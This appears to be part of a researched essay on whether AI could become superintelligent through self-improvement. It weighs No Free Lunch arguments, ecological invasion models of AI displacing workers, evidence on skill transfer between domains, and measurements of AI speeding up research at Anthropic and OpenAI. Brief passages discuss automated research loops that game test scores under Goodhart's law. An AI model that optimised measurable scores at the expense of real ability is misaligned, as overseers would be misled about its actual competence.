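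Suppose there are three boxes, and each either contains a prize or is empty. That makes eight possible problems. Someone who opens two boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight, whichever two they open. Choosing the second box according to what was in the first doesn't help, because whatever was in the first box, each unopened box has a prize in half of the remaining problems.

Now suppose there is exactly one prize, and it is never in the third box. Someone who opens the first two boxes always finds it, while someone who opens the first and third finds it half the time. Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If every problem in a set is equally likely, all algorithms tie only if shuffling the values among the places always produces another problem in the set. Shuffling can move the prize to the third box, so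 this set fails the test. They say that the problems people face in practice probably fail it too. For instance, if we shuffle the heights on a map, the result no longer looks like a landscape, because its hills don't rise gradually to a peak.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about learning. It measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Random data can rarely be compressed. The chance that a program even 20 bits shorter than the data could produce it is less than one in 500,000. Real data usually compresses well, and different kinds of it seem to share some structure. Goldblum and colleagues took tables about airline delays and other subjects, turned each row into a small image, and trained a network designed for photographs on these images. The network learned to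 make good predictions, even though the images looked nothing like photographs. The paper also notes that developers have replaced specialized programs for language and vision with networks of one general design.

Yudkowsky gave Chollet much the same answer, and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states it formally. If simpler problems are more likely, some learners do better than others on average, though the paper's ideal learners would need unlimited computing time.

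In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agrees that nobody should read the theorems as a claim that all problems are equally likely. But he adds that knowing they aren't equally likely doesn't tell us which algorithm to use. We also need to know that the algorithm suits the problems we will face. The success of general learners on real data is evidence that they suit those problems, and the mathematics can't replace that evidence.

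The theorem also describes a different kind of trade-off from those in a rainforest. A bird's beak trades off one food the bird could eat against another. In the theorem, a learner that does well on structured problems does badly on a vast number of patternless ones, which nobody wants to solve. It could be excellent at both proteins and laundry and do badly only on random noise. Hoel seems aware of this difficulty, since he says he doesn't want to rely directly on the proof. He prefers a looser "No Free Lunch principle", which rests on examples from evolution and engineering.

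### A reply to Kelly, claim by claim

The blogger Kaura replies to both Kelly and Hoel in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepts much of what Kelly says but denies that it makes us safe.

| Kelly's claim | Kaura's reply |
|---|---|
| "Smarter than humans" is meaningless | Some sets of skills still give more power over the world than ours do, whatever we call them |
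| No mind is general-purpose | An AI only has to be much better than us at the things that matter for power |
| Human thought is costly to reproduce | An AI doesn't have to think like a human to be dangerous |
| Intelligence has limits | Nothing suggests that they are close to the human level |
| Progress takes more than intelligence | People will give a useful AI data and ways to act, because they want its help |

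Kaura argues that many of the trade-offs that limit human brains come from being an animal. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain can use only so much energy, and much smaller neurons would fire at random. Evolution also selected people for getting along in a group, which sometimes rewards being likeable more than being right. An AI could be free of these constraints without losing anything it needs.

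Kaura also points out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, whereas we might expect the opposite if every gain in one ability reduced another. This is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it seems, because comparing people mostly shows who has more resources overall, which can hide the trade-offs each person faces. For example, people with big houses also tend to have expensive cars, though each of them still has to decide how much to spend on each.

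CITP Blog's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* argues that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's claims are true. Playing center field in baseball takes many skills, including running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league center fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them. This comparison again uses the dominance standard. The author expects machines to pass us gradually, in one dimension after another. A commenter objects that we know which skills make a good center fielder but have no such list for intelligence.

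### The animal that makes tools

Humans are the obvious counterexample to the idea that generalists always lose. They can't live in a deep-sea vent or outswim a seal, but they live in almost every habitat on land, from deserts to the Arctic. Kaura suggests that human civilization comes fairly close to Hoel's superorganism. Tardigrades can survive disasters that would kill us, but people could clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they wanted to, and tardigrades couldn't clear it of people.

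People compete in many niches mostly by making specialized tools, without changing their bodies. They have no fur, so they make coats, and they swim badly, so they build boats and nets. A general AI might likewise run a protein-folding program instead of learning to predict protein structures itself. Hoel says that specialists will outcompete a general AI, but Kaura replies that someone has to decide which specialists to build and interpret their results. A general AI may eventually do that better than people.

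Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans have general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but he is bad at chess by a computer's standards. They argue that people adapt well only to the kinds of task evolution prepared them for, and don't notice the rest. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

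That may well be true, but the fraction includes farming, metalworking and group hunting, and it was enough to make life very hard for other species. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* mentions a proposal that modern humans, as they spread out of Africa, hunted so many plant-eating animals that some other predators disappeared. Those predators were presumably better than people at chasing and biting.

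### When a newcomer can invade

A rainforest has no top, but it can still have thresholds. Ecologists have studied for decades when a new species can establish itself, and their standard model has a sharp threshold.

Each species has a *carrying capacity*, K, which is the number of individuals that the habitat can support if the other species is absent. Suppose that a resident species has a carrying capacity of 100 and a newcomer has one of 50. Let N₁ and N₂ be their numbers. The newcomer's growth rate is

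r × (1 − (N₂ + βN₁) / 50)

where r is its growth rate with no competition. The number β is the resident's competitive effect. If β is 1, each resident holds the newcomers back as much as another newcomer would. If β is 0, the species don't compete.

When the first few newcomers arrive, N₂ is close to 0 and N₁ is 100. The newcomers' growth rate is then r × (1 − 2β), so they multiply if β is below 0.5 and die out if it is above.

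Crossing this threshold lets the newcomers grow in number, but the growth can be slow. If r is 100% a year and β is 0.49, they grow by only 2% a year and take about 35 years to double. If β is 0.4, they take about three and a half years.

Whether the resident survives depends on the effect in the other direction, α. If the newcomers had the habitat to themselves, there would be 50 of them, and a few residents could make a comeback only if 100 − 50α were above zero, which means an α below 2. There are therefore four possible outcomes, as *Incorporating the soil environment and microbial community into plant competition theory* explains for plants:

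| | Newcomer's effect below 2 | Newcomer's effect above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's effect below 0.5 | Both survive | The newcomer replaces the resident |
| Resident's effect above 0.5 | The resident keeps the newcomer out | Whichever has the head start wins |

*In vitro competition between two transmissible cancers* applies the same model to two contagious tumours of Tasmanian devils, to predict whether one would replace the other. *Consequences of spatial patterns for coexistence in species-rich plant communities* extends the test to a whole forest, examining whether a rare newcomer can grow when all the other species are at their usual numbers.

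The newcomer can replace the resident even though the habitat supports only half as many newcomers as residents, as long as it harms the resident enough and suffers little harm in return. Rats have wiped out birds on many islands without being better than birds in any general sense.

*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds culture to a competition model. According to Popular Archaeology, a small group of modern humans in the model could completely displace a larger Neanderthal population if its cultural advantage was big enough. Stanford News (2016) stresses that the modern humans didn't have to outnumber the Neanderthals first. This is the closest thing in ecology to a threshold of intelligence, but the threshold applies to the *difference* between two species, so neither has to reach a particular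 level.

It is less clear that this happened. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, find that the two species used similar niches, which fits with competition. But Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, show that Neanderthals might have died out because there were so few of them. Inbreeding, bad luck and the difficulty small groups have in keeping their numbers up could have been enough, even if Neanderthals had been just as clever as modern humans and had never competed with them.

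### Invasion by software

We can apply the model to AI by letting the number of individuals stand for the amount of work that each kind of worker does. Carrying capacity is then how much work customers would give that kind of worker, at its current price and quality, if it had no competition. The competitive effect is how much of the newcomer's possible work disappears with each job the resident does.

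Suppose human translators do 100 jobs a day, and an AI could do exactly the same jobs. Each job that one does is a job the other can't have, so both effects are 1. The AI's growth rate is then above zero only if its carrying capacity is more than 100. At first the AI is too unreliable for most customers, and its carrying capacity is 40. As it gets better and cheaper, people who would never have paid a translator start to want translations, and its carrying capacity eventually rises to 101. The AI can then invade and displace the translators. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, the principle that two species that compete for exactly the same things can't coexist for long.

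If AI does partly different work from people, both effects are smaller and the two groups can share the market. Kelly mostly expects this, with AI as a kind of alien colleague that is useful because it thinks differently from us. Sharing the market depends on the differences lasting, and a model that improves at the work people still do better is moving into their niche.

The analogy fails in several ways. People decide how many copies of an AI system to run, so a company can support a new AI system that loses money for years, and a government can ban a profitable one. Developers can also change a system's abilities in months or copy a rival's methods, but a jaguar can't copy an eagle's wings. The species in this model can only harm each other, whereas a translator may get more done with an AI's help. And a translator who loses the market can look for other work instead of dying out, at least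 until AI can do that work too.

These differences make the exact numbers useless for forecasting, and most of the differences suggest that AI systems could displace each other faster than species do. Kaura also warns that competition between AIs doesn't have to resemble evolution, because an AI in development faces much less scarcity than any animal. But the general result doesn't depend on biology. When two kinds of worker compete for the same jobs, a small change in cost or quality can decide which one remains.

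In the rainforest picture, therefore, there is no level of intelligence at which an AI becomes superior to everything else. Each niche has its own threshold at which one kind of system starts to displace another. To cross one, an AI doesn't need to improve itself or be good at anything else. AI research is one of these niches. If AI displaces human researchers there, the loop gain determines whether progress then sustains itself, as in the ladder picture. How many other niches the resulting systems could invade depends on how much their skill at AI research helps them elsewhere.

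## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work

An AI that is far better than people at AI research would still have to become good at medicine, law and running a company. It could do so in two ways. Its skill at research might help directly with other work, as playing the piano helps a little with playing the organ. Or it might invent better learning methods, which developers could use to train models for other work. The ladder picture is right only if at least one of these works quickly and in almost every field.

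Many people in the industry expect that. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, estimates in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there is at least a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He compares this to crossing the Rubicon into a future that is almost impossible to forecast. Reed quotes that line to disagree with it.

### Reed's argument from practice

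Reed thinks that an isolated data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would not soon learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. The argument has five steps:

1. Most skills take practice, for AI as well as for people.
2. In most kinds of work, AI companies can't give their models suitable practice data.
3. Learning more from each example won't help, because for most tasks the data doesn't exist.
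4. Simulations can't replace it.
5. So in most fields, superintelligence has to wait until companies have put AI to work across the economy.

As evidence for the first step, Reed points to how companies improve their models now. Mechanize, a firm that builds practice tasks for AI, describes an engineer spending a week on each task to fix a single failure in a leading model. If skills carried over easily, developers wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time.

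The second step depends on the difference between doing a task and writing about it. Programmers post their actual work online, but people who negotiate or raise money mostly post advice. Reed compares training a model on this advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

The third step is the boldest. Suppose a model needs a million worked examples to master a job, and a better learning method cuts this to a thousand. AI could then learn a field with 10,000 usable records, but still couldn't learn one with none. Reed thinks most fields have almost none. That seems too strong, since hospitals, courts and companies keep enormous records, though AI companies often can't get access to them. Reed partly concedes this by advising the owners of such data to use their bargaining power.

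Reed thinks simulations fail partly because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Suppose an automated laboratory can make one of two changes to a model. The first raises its score on a management test by 3 points and makes it a slightly better manager, while the second raises the score by 8 points but makes it a slightly worse one. If the laboratory can measure only the score, it picks the second. After ten such rounds, the score has risen by 80 points and the model is a worse manager than it was at the start.

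Tests can miss flaws even in programming, where they are unusually good. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known benchmark. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) also predicts that automated AI research will focus by default on what it can measure, and raises the concern that this would make misaligned models worse.

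Reed's other reason is more speculative and comes from economics. Nobody knows whether customers want a new product until someone offers it to them. On this view, the customers' choices create the information, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. This argument applies well to business and politics, but much less to biology, where the way a protein folds doesn't depend on anyone's choices.

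### When the answer comes late

In some fields, people can find out whether an idea works, but only slowly. Catalini argues in *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity* that the difficulty of checking an idea depends mainly on its field. A business strategy, for example, may take years to succeed or fail.

A research loop gets 3,650 rounds of feedback in a decade if each experiment takes a day, but only five if each takes two years, as a drug trial might. A company could run a thousand trials at once, but none of them could build on what the others found. A more intelligent researcher would choose better trials and might find a quick laboratory test that predicts the slow result, but without such a test would still have to wait for each trial to finish.

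Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses the atomic bomb as an example in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. So the bomb would have cost almost as much if the physicists had worked for nothing. But costs don't measure importance, and Oppenheimer told Congress that there would have been no bomb without the scientists.

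In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Séb Krier adds institutions to the list of causes of delay. Krier expects AI to speed up model development, but thinks many obstacles outside the laboratory are structural and won't disappear as models improve. Companies have to sell their models to pay for the next ones, and they learn what a model can't do by watching customers use it.

Suppose someone tells an AI to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's. It hires a second AI to build a data centre, the second hires a third to mine copper, and the third hires a fourth to build a power plant. Krier grants that 99.9% of this economy could consist of AIs trading with each other, without waiting for human customers. But the cure would still have to work in human bodies, and people would still have to decide what risks to accept. Finding ways around such obstacles takes time too. Indian drug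 companies found far cheaper manufacturing methods in the 1990s, but needed years of trials and dealings with regulators before those methods changed the industry.

Many of these delays affect what AI does in the world but not what it can do. A hospital that refuses to use a diagnostic system doesn't make the system worse at diagnosis. But if the system can improve only by seeing what happens to patients, the refusal also limits its ability. Krier's bottlenecks therefore support Reed's conclusion only in fields where AI has to learn from being used.

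### Diminishing returns to being smarter

Each gain in intelligence may be less useful than the last. Chollet used the comparison with an ever rounder ball to describe learning from experience. On Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith applies a similar idea to everyday judgement. Smith says that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao's advice on where to have lunch would sound like that of any fairly smart person. AI may far surpass Tao at mathematics without ever giving much better advice about lunch than a thoughtful human.

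Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that luck limits performance at many important tasks and that people are already close to the limit. If the favourite wins 70% of elections and nothing measurable beforehand would improve the forecast, the best possible forecaster is right 70% of the time. If a person is right 68% of the time, AI can do better by only two percentage points. Chess has no such limit near the human level, so computers could become much better at it than people.

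Chaos imposes a different limit. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in the precision of our instruments adds only about ten days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

These are good reasons to think that superintelligence would be weaker in some fields than the word suggests. They don't show that the loop inside AI research is weak, since an AI could find a better training method even if it couldn't forecast elections or the weather well. Small advantages can also be worth a lot. For example, a trader who is right 51% of the time can get rich by making enough bets.

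### Patel's comparison with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to share much of Reed's scepticism. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that a supply chain of companies was teaching models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, and argued that this approach was doomed if a human-like learner was really close. Less than a year later, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted that AIs would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind.

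In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes their results in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about polynomials. OpenAI then announced solutions to ten more major open problems. The Korea Times reports that by October OpenAI's models had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

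Patel accepts Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence so far of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics, but thinks this matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and often care about a conjecture mainly because proving it might lead to a new theory, whereas AI companies want a method that works, even if nobody understands why. Persistence and knowledge of many neighbouring fields have been enough to solve famous problems, and may be enough to find better training methods too. Patel cites an AI researcher, Sholto Douglas, who believes people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining ideas that already existed.

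The history of science gives some reason to doubt that skill at AI research carries over to other work. Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discusses the origins of group theory, the study of symmetry, in Patel's *Grant Sanderson*. Lagrange noticed that symmetry was useful for thinking about polynomial equations, but this didn't solve the problem he was working on. Galois took the idea much further, but the French academy rejected his papers, and mathematicians took about a century to agree that it was a good one. Patel's *Terence Tao* includes a similar story from astronomy. Copernicus's model at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, so a loop that kept whichever model scored best would have discarded it.

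Some ideas in AI research may also look worse before they look better. Patel's best reply is that deep learning has advanced for about fifteen years without much new theory. AI could therefore plausibly get very good at AI research, but whether this would help with anything else remains open.

### Better learning methods

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that skill at AI research will carry over to other work because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer to translate text, and it turned out to be good at writing and making images. They first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use them for many other things. Patel admits that current AIs are still worse than people at almost everything. But GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly every task, and Patel expects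 automated research to produce that much progress in a single year.

According to this argument, an AI that does AI research could make a later model better at law without knowing any law, by improving the method the model learns with. A better learning method might raise a model's ability at most tasks even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no single scale of intelligence.

Patel's answer to Goodhart's law is to use many different tests. A trick that raises the score on one test usually won't work on ten different ones, while a real improvement in learning raises scores on all of them. Suppose the useful change from the management example raises scores by 3 points on each of ten tests, for a total of 30, and the harmful one raises a single score by 8. The laboratory would now pick the useful change. Patel suggests measures such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't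 seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

Most of Patel's ten tests give quick results, so they wouldn't reveal that a model was bad at work whose results take years to appear. Reed anticipates a version of the idea in which the laboratory invents an AI that learns new jobs almost instantly once it leaves the laboratory. Reed asks how the laboratory would know which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on.

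Humans are a partial counterexample to Reed's argument. Evolution did not select our ancestors for their ability to run companies, yet some people learn to do it well. But they first spent years working in companies, which supports Reed's claim about practice. An AI with many copies could practise in thousands of companies at once and pool what it learned, if that many companies allowed it.

Reed and Patel agree that better data has contributed more to recent progress than better algorithms. In a study that Patel paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, the data explained more of the improvement. Reed concludes that AI companies will need new data from each field. Patel replies that the improvements came mostly from filtering text better and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without knowing any other field. Both may be right, because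 better filtering helps in fields that already have plenty of text but can't supply information that nobody recorded.

### Proofs and diagnoses

We can look for the effect of feedback by comparing mathematics with medicine, where answers are harder to check. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which started with a short description of a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could look things up, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases that were more typical, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

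Much of this ability seems to come from a general model. In an earlier version of the study, reported in eWeek's *The Rise of the AI Doctor*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 78.6% on the hard cases by itself, and Microsoft's system scored 85.5%. o3's success at diagnosis supports Patel, because researchers first developed this type of model on mathematics and programming. The results also count against the idea that people are near the limit in every field, although the doctors in the study worked alone and the cases were outside most generalists' experience.

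But the study tests a part of medicine that resembles mathematics, because every case has a known answer. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that the emergency cases include only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. If the file lacked a test result, the program playing the patient could make one up. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the diagnosis in 13. If the other records had errors at that rate, a doctor who was always right would be marked wrong on nearly a fifth of them.

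In a different study in *Science*, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), an OpenAI reasoning model worked from real patients' emergency records and again matched or beat the doctors. We can't tell from either result whether patients would get better treatment. Microsoft plans to have its system talk to patients at a Boston hospital, which will be a harder test of whether the skill carries over beyond written records.

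Medicine also has an enormous written record of cases and their outcomes, so it is not one of the fields without data that Reed has in mind. AI's success at diagnosis therefore fits Reed's view too.

### Training on one skill and testing others

Experiments can test transfer more directly. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with rewards for correct final answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, with rewards from a second AI that had learned what people prefer. They then tested both copies on several kinds of work.

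| Score (%) | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| After mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| After conversation | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training a model on mathematics raised its programming score by 24 points, though the training problems included almost no programming. It didn't help with the science questions, and it improved conversation only about 45% as much as training on conversation did. More training of the same sort didn't seem to close that gap. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, scored 30.3% in conversation. Reed would expect this, since rewarding correct answers does little to make a model better at conversation.

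Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. *When Domains Interact* (2026) similarly found that training on any of mathematics, science, logic or puzzles made a model better at mathematics, but that its logic and puzzle skills hardly improved without specific training. Measuring transfer only by mathematics scores will therefore overestimate it.

Results also vary from model to model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. The Qwen model improved on eight and got worse on six, while the Gemma model improved on four and got worse on ten. At using software tools, the Qwen model's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and the Gemma model's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

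Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the strategies that training encourages. On 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. The model improves at other tasks that need a strategy suited to mathematics, and gets worse at those that need a strategy it now uses less.

The training method also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested about 20 mathematics models and found that most had not carried their gains over to other fields. They then trained copies of one model. On a test of following instructions, a copy that imitated a stronger model's solutions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while a copy that learned by trial and error stayed at about 70%. But when Cheng and colleagues trained the same starting model by trial and error on problems from the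 same collection, it lost more than six points on that test.

Some of what looks like transfer may be a model making better use of abilities it already had. In Cheng and colleagues' study, training raised Qwen's chance of solving a competition problem on the first attempt from 16% to 33%. Yet given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 90% and the trained one 83%. Training sometimes does more than bring out existing abilities, though. On a planning puzzle that the model had rarely solved before, it raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

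All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and none practised AI research. The experiments also tested whether skills carry over within one model, not how widely a newly invented learning method would help. Still, they make it hard to believe that practice at one kind of reasoning reliably improves everything else.

### How much transfer each picture needs

Suppose each doubling of AI research output brings some fraction of a doubling in another field, such as law. If the fraction is 50%, ten doublings of research bring five doublings in law, a 32-fold increase. The table shows how long that increase takes if the first doubling of research takes a year. It uses the same values of λ and β as the earlier table of doubling times, so each doubling of research takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

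| Fraction that carries over | Doublings of research needed | r = 0.7 (λ = 0.7, β = 1) | r = 1 (λ = β) | r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 8 years | 5 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10 | 30 years | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| 10% | 50 | 140,000 years | 50 years | 14.5 years |

When the loop is weak, poor transfer is enough to keep other fields from getting far. With a loop gain above 1, poor transfer seems only to delay their progress, provided the loop keeps running. But the loop would very probably hit some limit before 50 doublings, which would multiply research output about a quadrillion times. If it stopped after ten doublings, a field with 10% transfer would have improved only twofold.

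The ladder picture therefore holds only if the fraction is high in almost every field. A high average isn't enough, because an AI dominates people only when it has passed them at the task where it improves most slowly. If Patel is right about learning methods, the fraction could be high for work that leaves good records and gives quick feedback. For other work, the ladder picture holds only if Reed is wrong about practice.

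The liquid picture is compatible with almost any fraction, as long as it is higher for similar tasks than for distant ones. The jump from mathematics to programming fits this well, as does the weaker effect on conversation. If the fraction were close to 100% everywhere, the liquid would be thin enough to behave like Moravec's sea, with one level for all tasks.

In the rainforest picture, little skill should carry over between distant niches, and some gains should come with losses, as they did for the Qwen and Gemma models. The picture would be hard to defend if one improvement in AI research kept making models better at nearly everything, including jobs for which nobody had collected data.

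## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

In an early 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) repeated the experiment and found weak evidence of a speed-up. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

Since then, AI companies have begun to release measurements of their own research. These are the closest thing yet to direct evidence about the self-improvement loop, though people still do much of the work in it.

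### Two years of progress in one

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and records of code, and they held about 15 interviews. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report's main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

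The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-times speed-up with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased Anthropic models.

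The zero and unit of such an index are arbitrary, but changing them doesn't affect the ratio of two growth rates. The choice of tests matters more, because the AECI consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Reed and other sceptics would expect AI to improve fastest on those tasks. A doubled pace on this index is compatible with a much smaller change in AI's ability to run a company.

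METR gives other reasons the estimate could be wrong, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. But some growth rates have recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects were growing.

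The doubled pace may also have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and Infobae puts METR's estimate of the share at about 80%, which METR regards as very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

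Outsiders can't properly check this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal, arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says it's hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

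That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. The withheld evidence may not be decisive, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported a much bigger change. In informal polls and interviews, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them quickly, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

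One reason for the gap is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher asks an AI for ten extra charts, which would have taken ten hours to draw by hand, and gets them in ten minutes. The researcher worked sixty times as fast, but the charts may be worth almost nothing. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey published in May. People reported that AI made their work about three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

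The amount of code researchers produce is a poor measure of research speed for a similar reason. In July, METR (2026) analysed how much an eightfold rise in researchers' code output at Anthropic could have sped up their research. The speedup depends on how well extra code can substitute for the rest of their work, such as deciding what to try and interpreting results.

If extra code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers will use the time they save on coding to do more of that other work. In METR's example, they would produce eight times as much code in about a third of the time, so they would have to code at least 23 times as fast, and their research would go 2.75 times as fast. If extra code is a good substitute, they would spend almost all their time coding, nearly twice as much as before, and would need to produce only 4.2 times as much code per hour. The same eightfold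 rise in code is therefore consistent with very different changes in how people work, and neither amounts to eight times as much research.

Even people who take an intelligence explosion seriously doubt the largest claims about productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a claim that an earlier Anthropic model quadrupled staff productivity. Its author would expect powerful AI much sooner if the figure were right, and would like to survey employees who understand exactly what each measure of productivity means.

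### What agents can do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how an AI program classified researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimating how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. The November update, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

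Agents finish 35% of the six-hour tasks. If each were simply two three-hour tasks in a row, an agent that succeeded at each half 46% of the time would finish only 21%. The longer tasks therefore can't be simple chains of shorter ones in which every failure is final. Perhaps agents correct some of their mistakes, or researchers hand over long tasks only when they look manageable.

The second possibility affects all these numbers, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. Success rates will rise even without better agents if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well, but will understate the agents' improvement if researchers have started giving them harder tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from changes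 in what researchers delegate.

Success also depends on the kind of work. The following figures come from OpenAI's update, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories overlap.

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
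| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

This jaggedness within a single profession supports the picture of several pumps at different heights better than the idea of one critical level at which an AI can suddenly do AI research.

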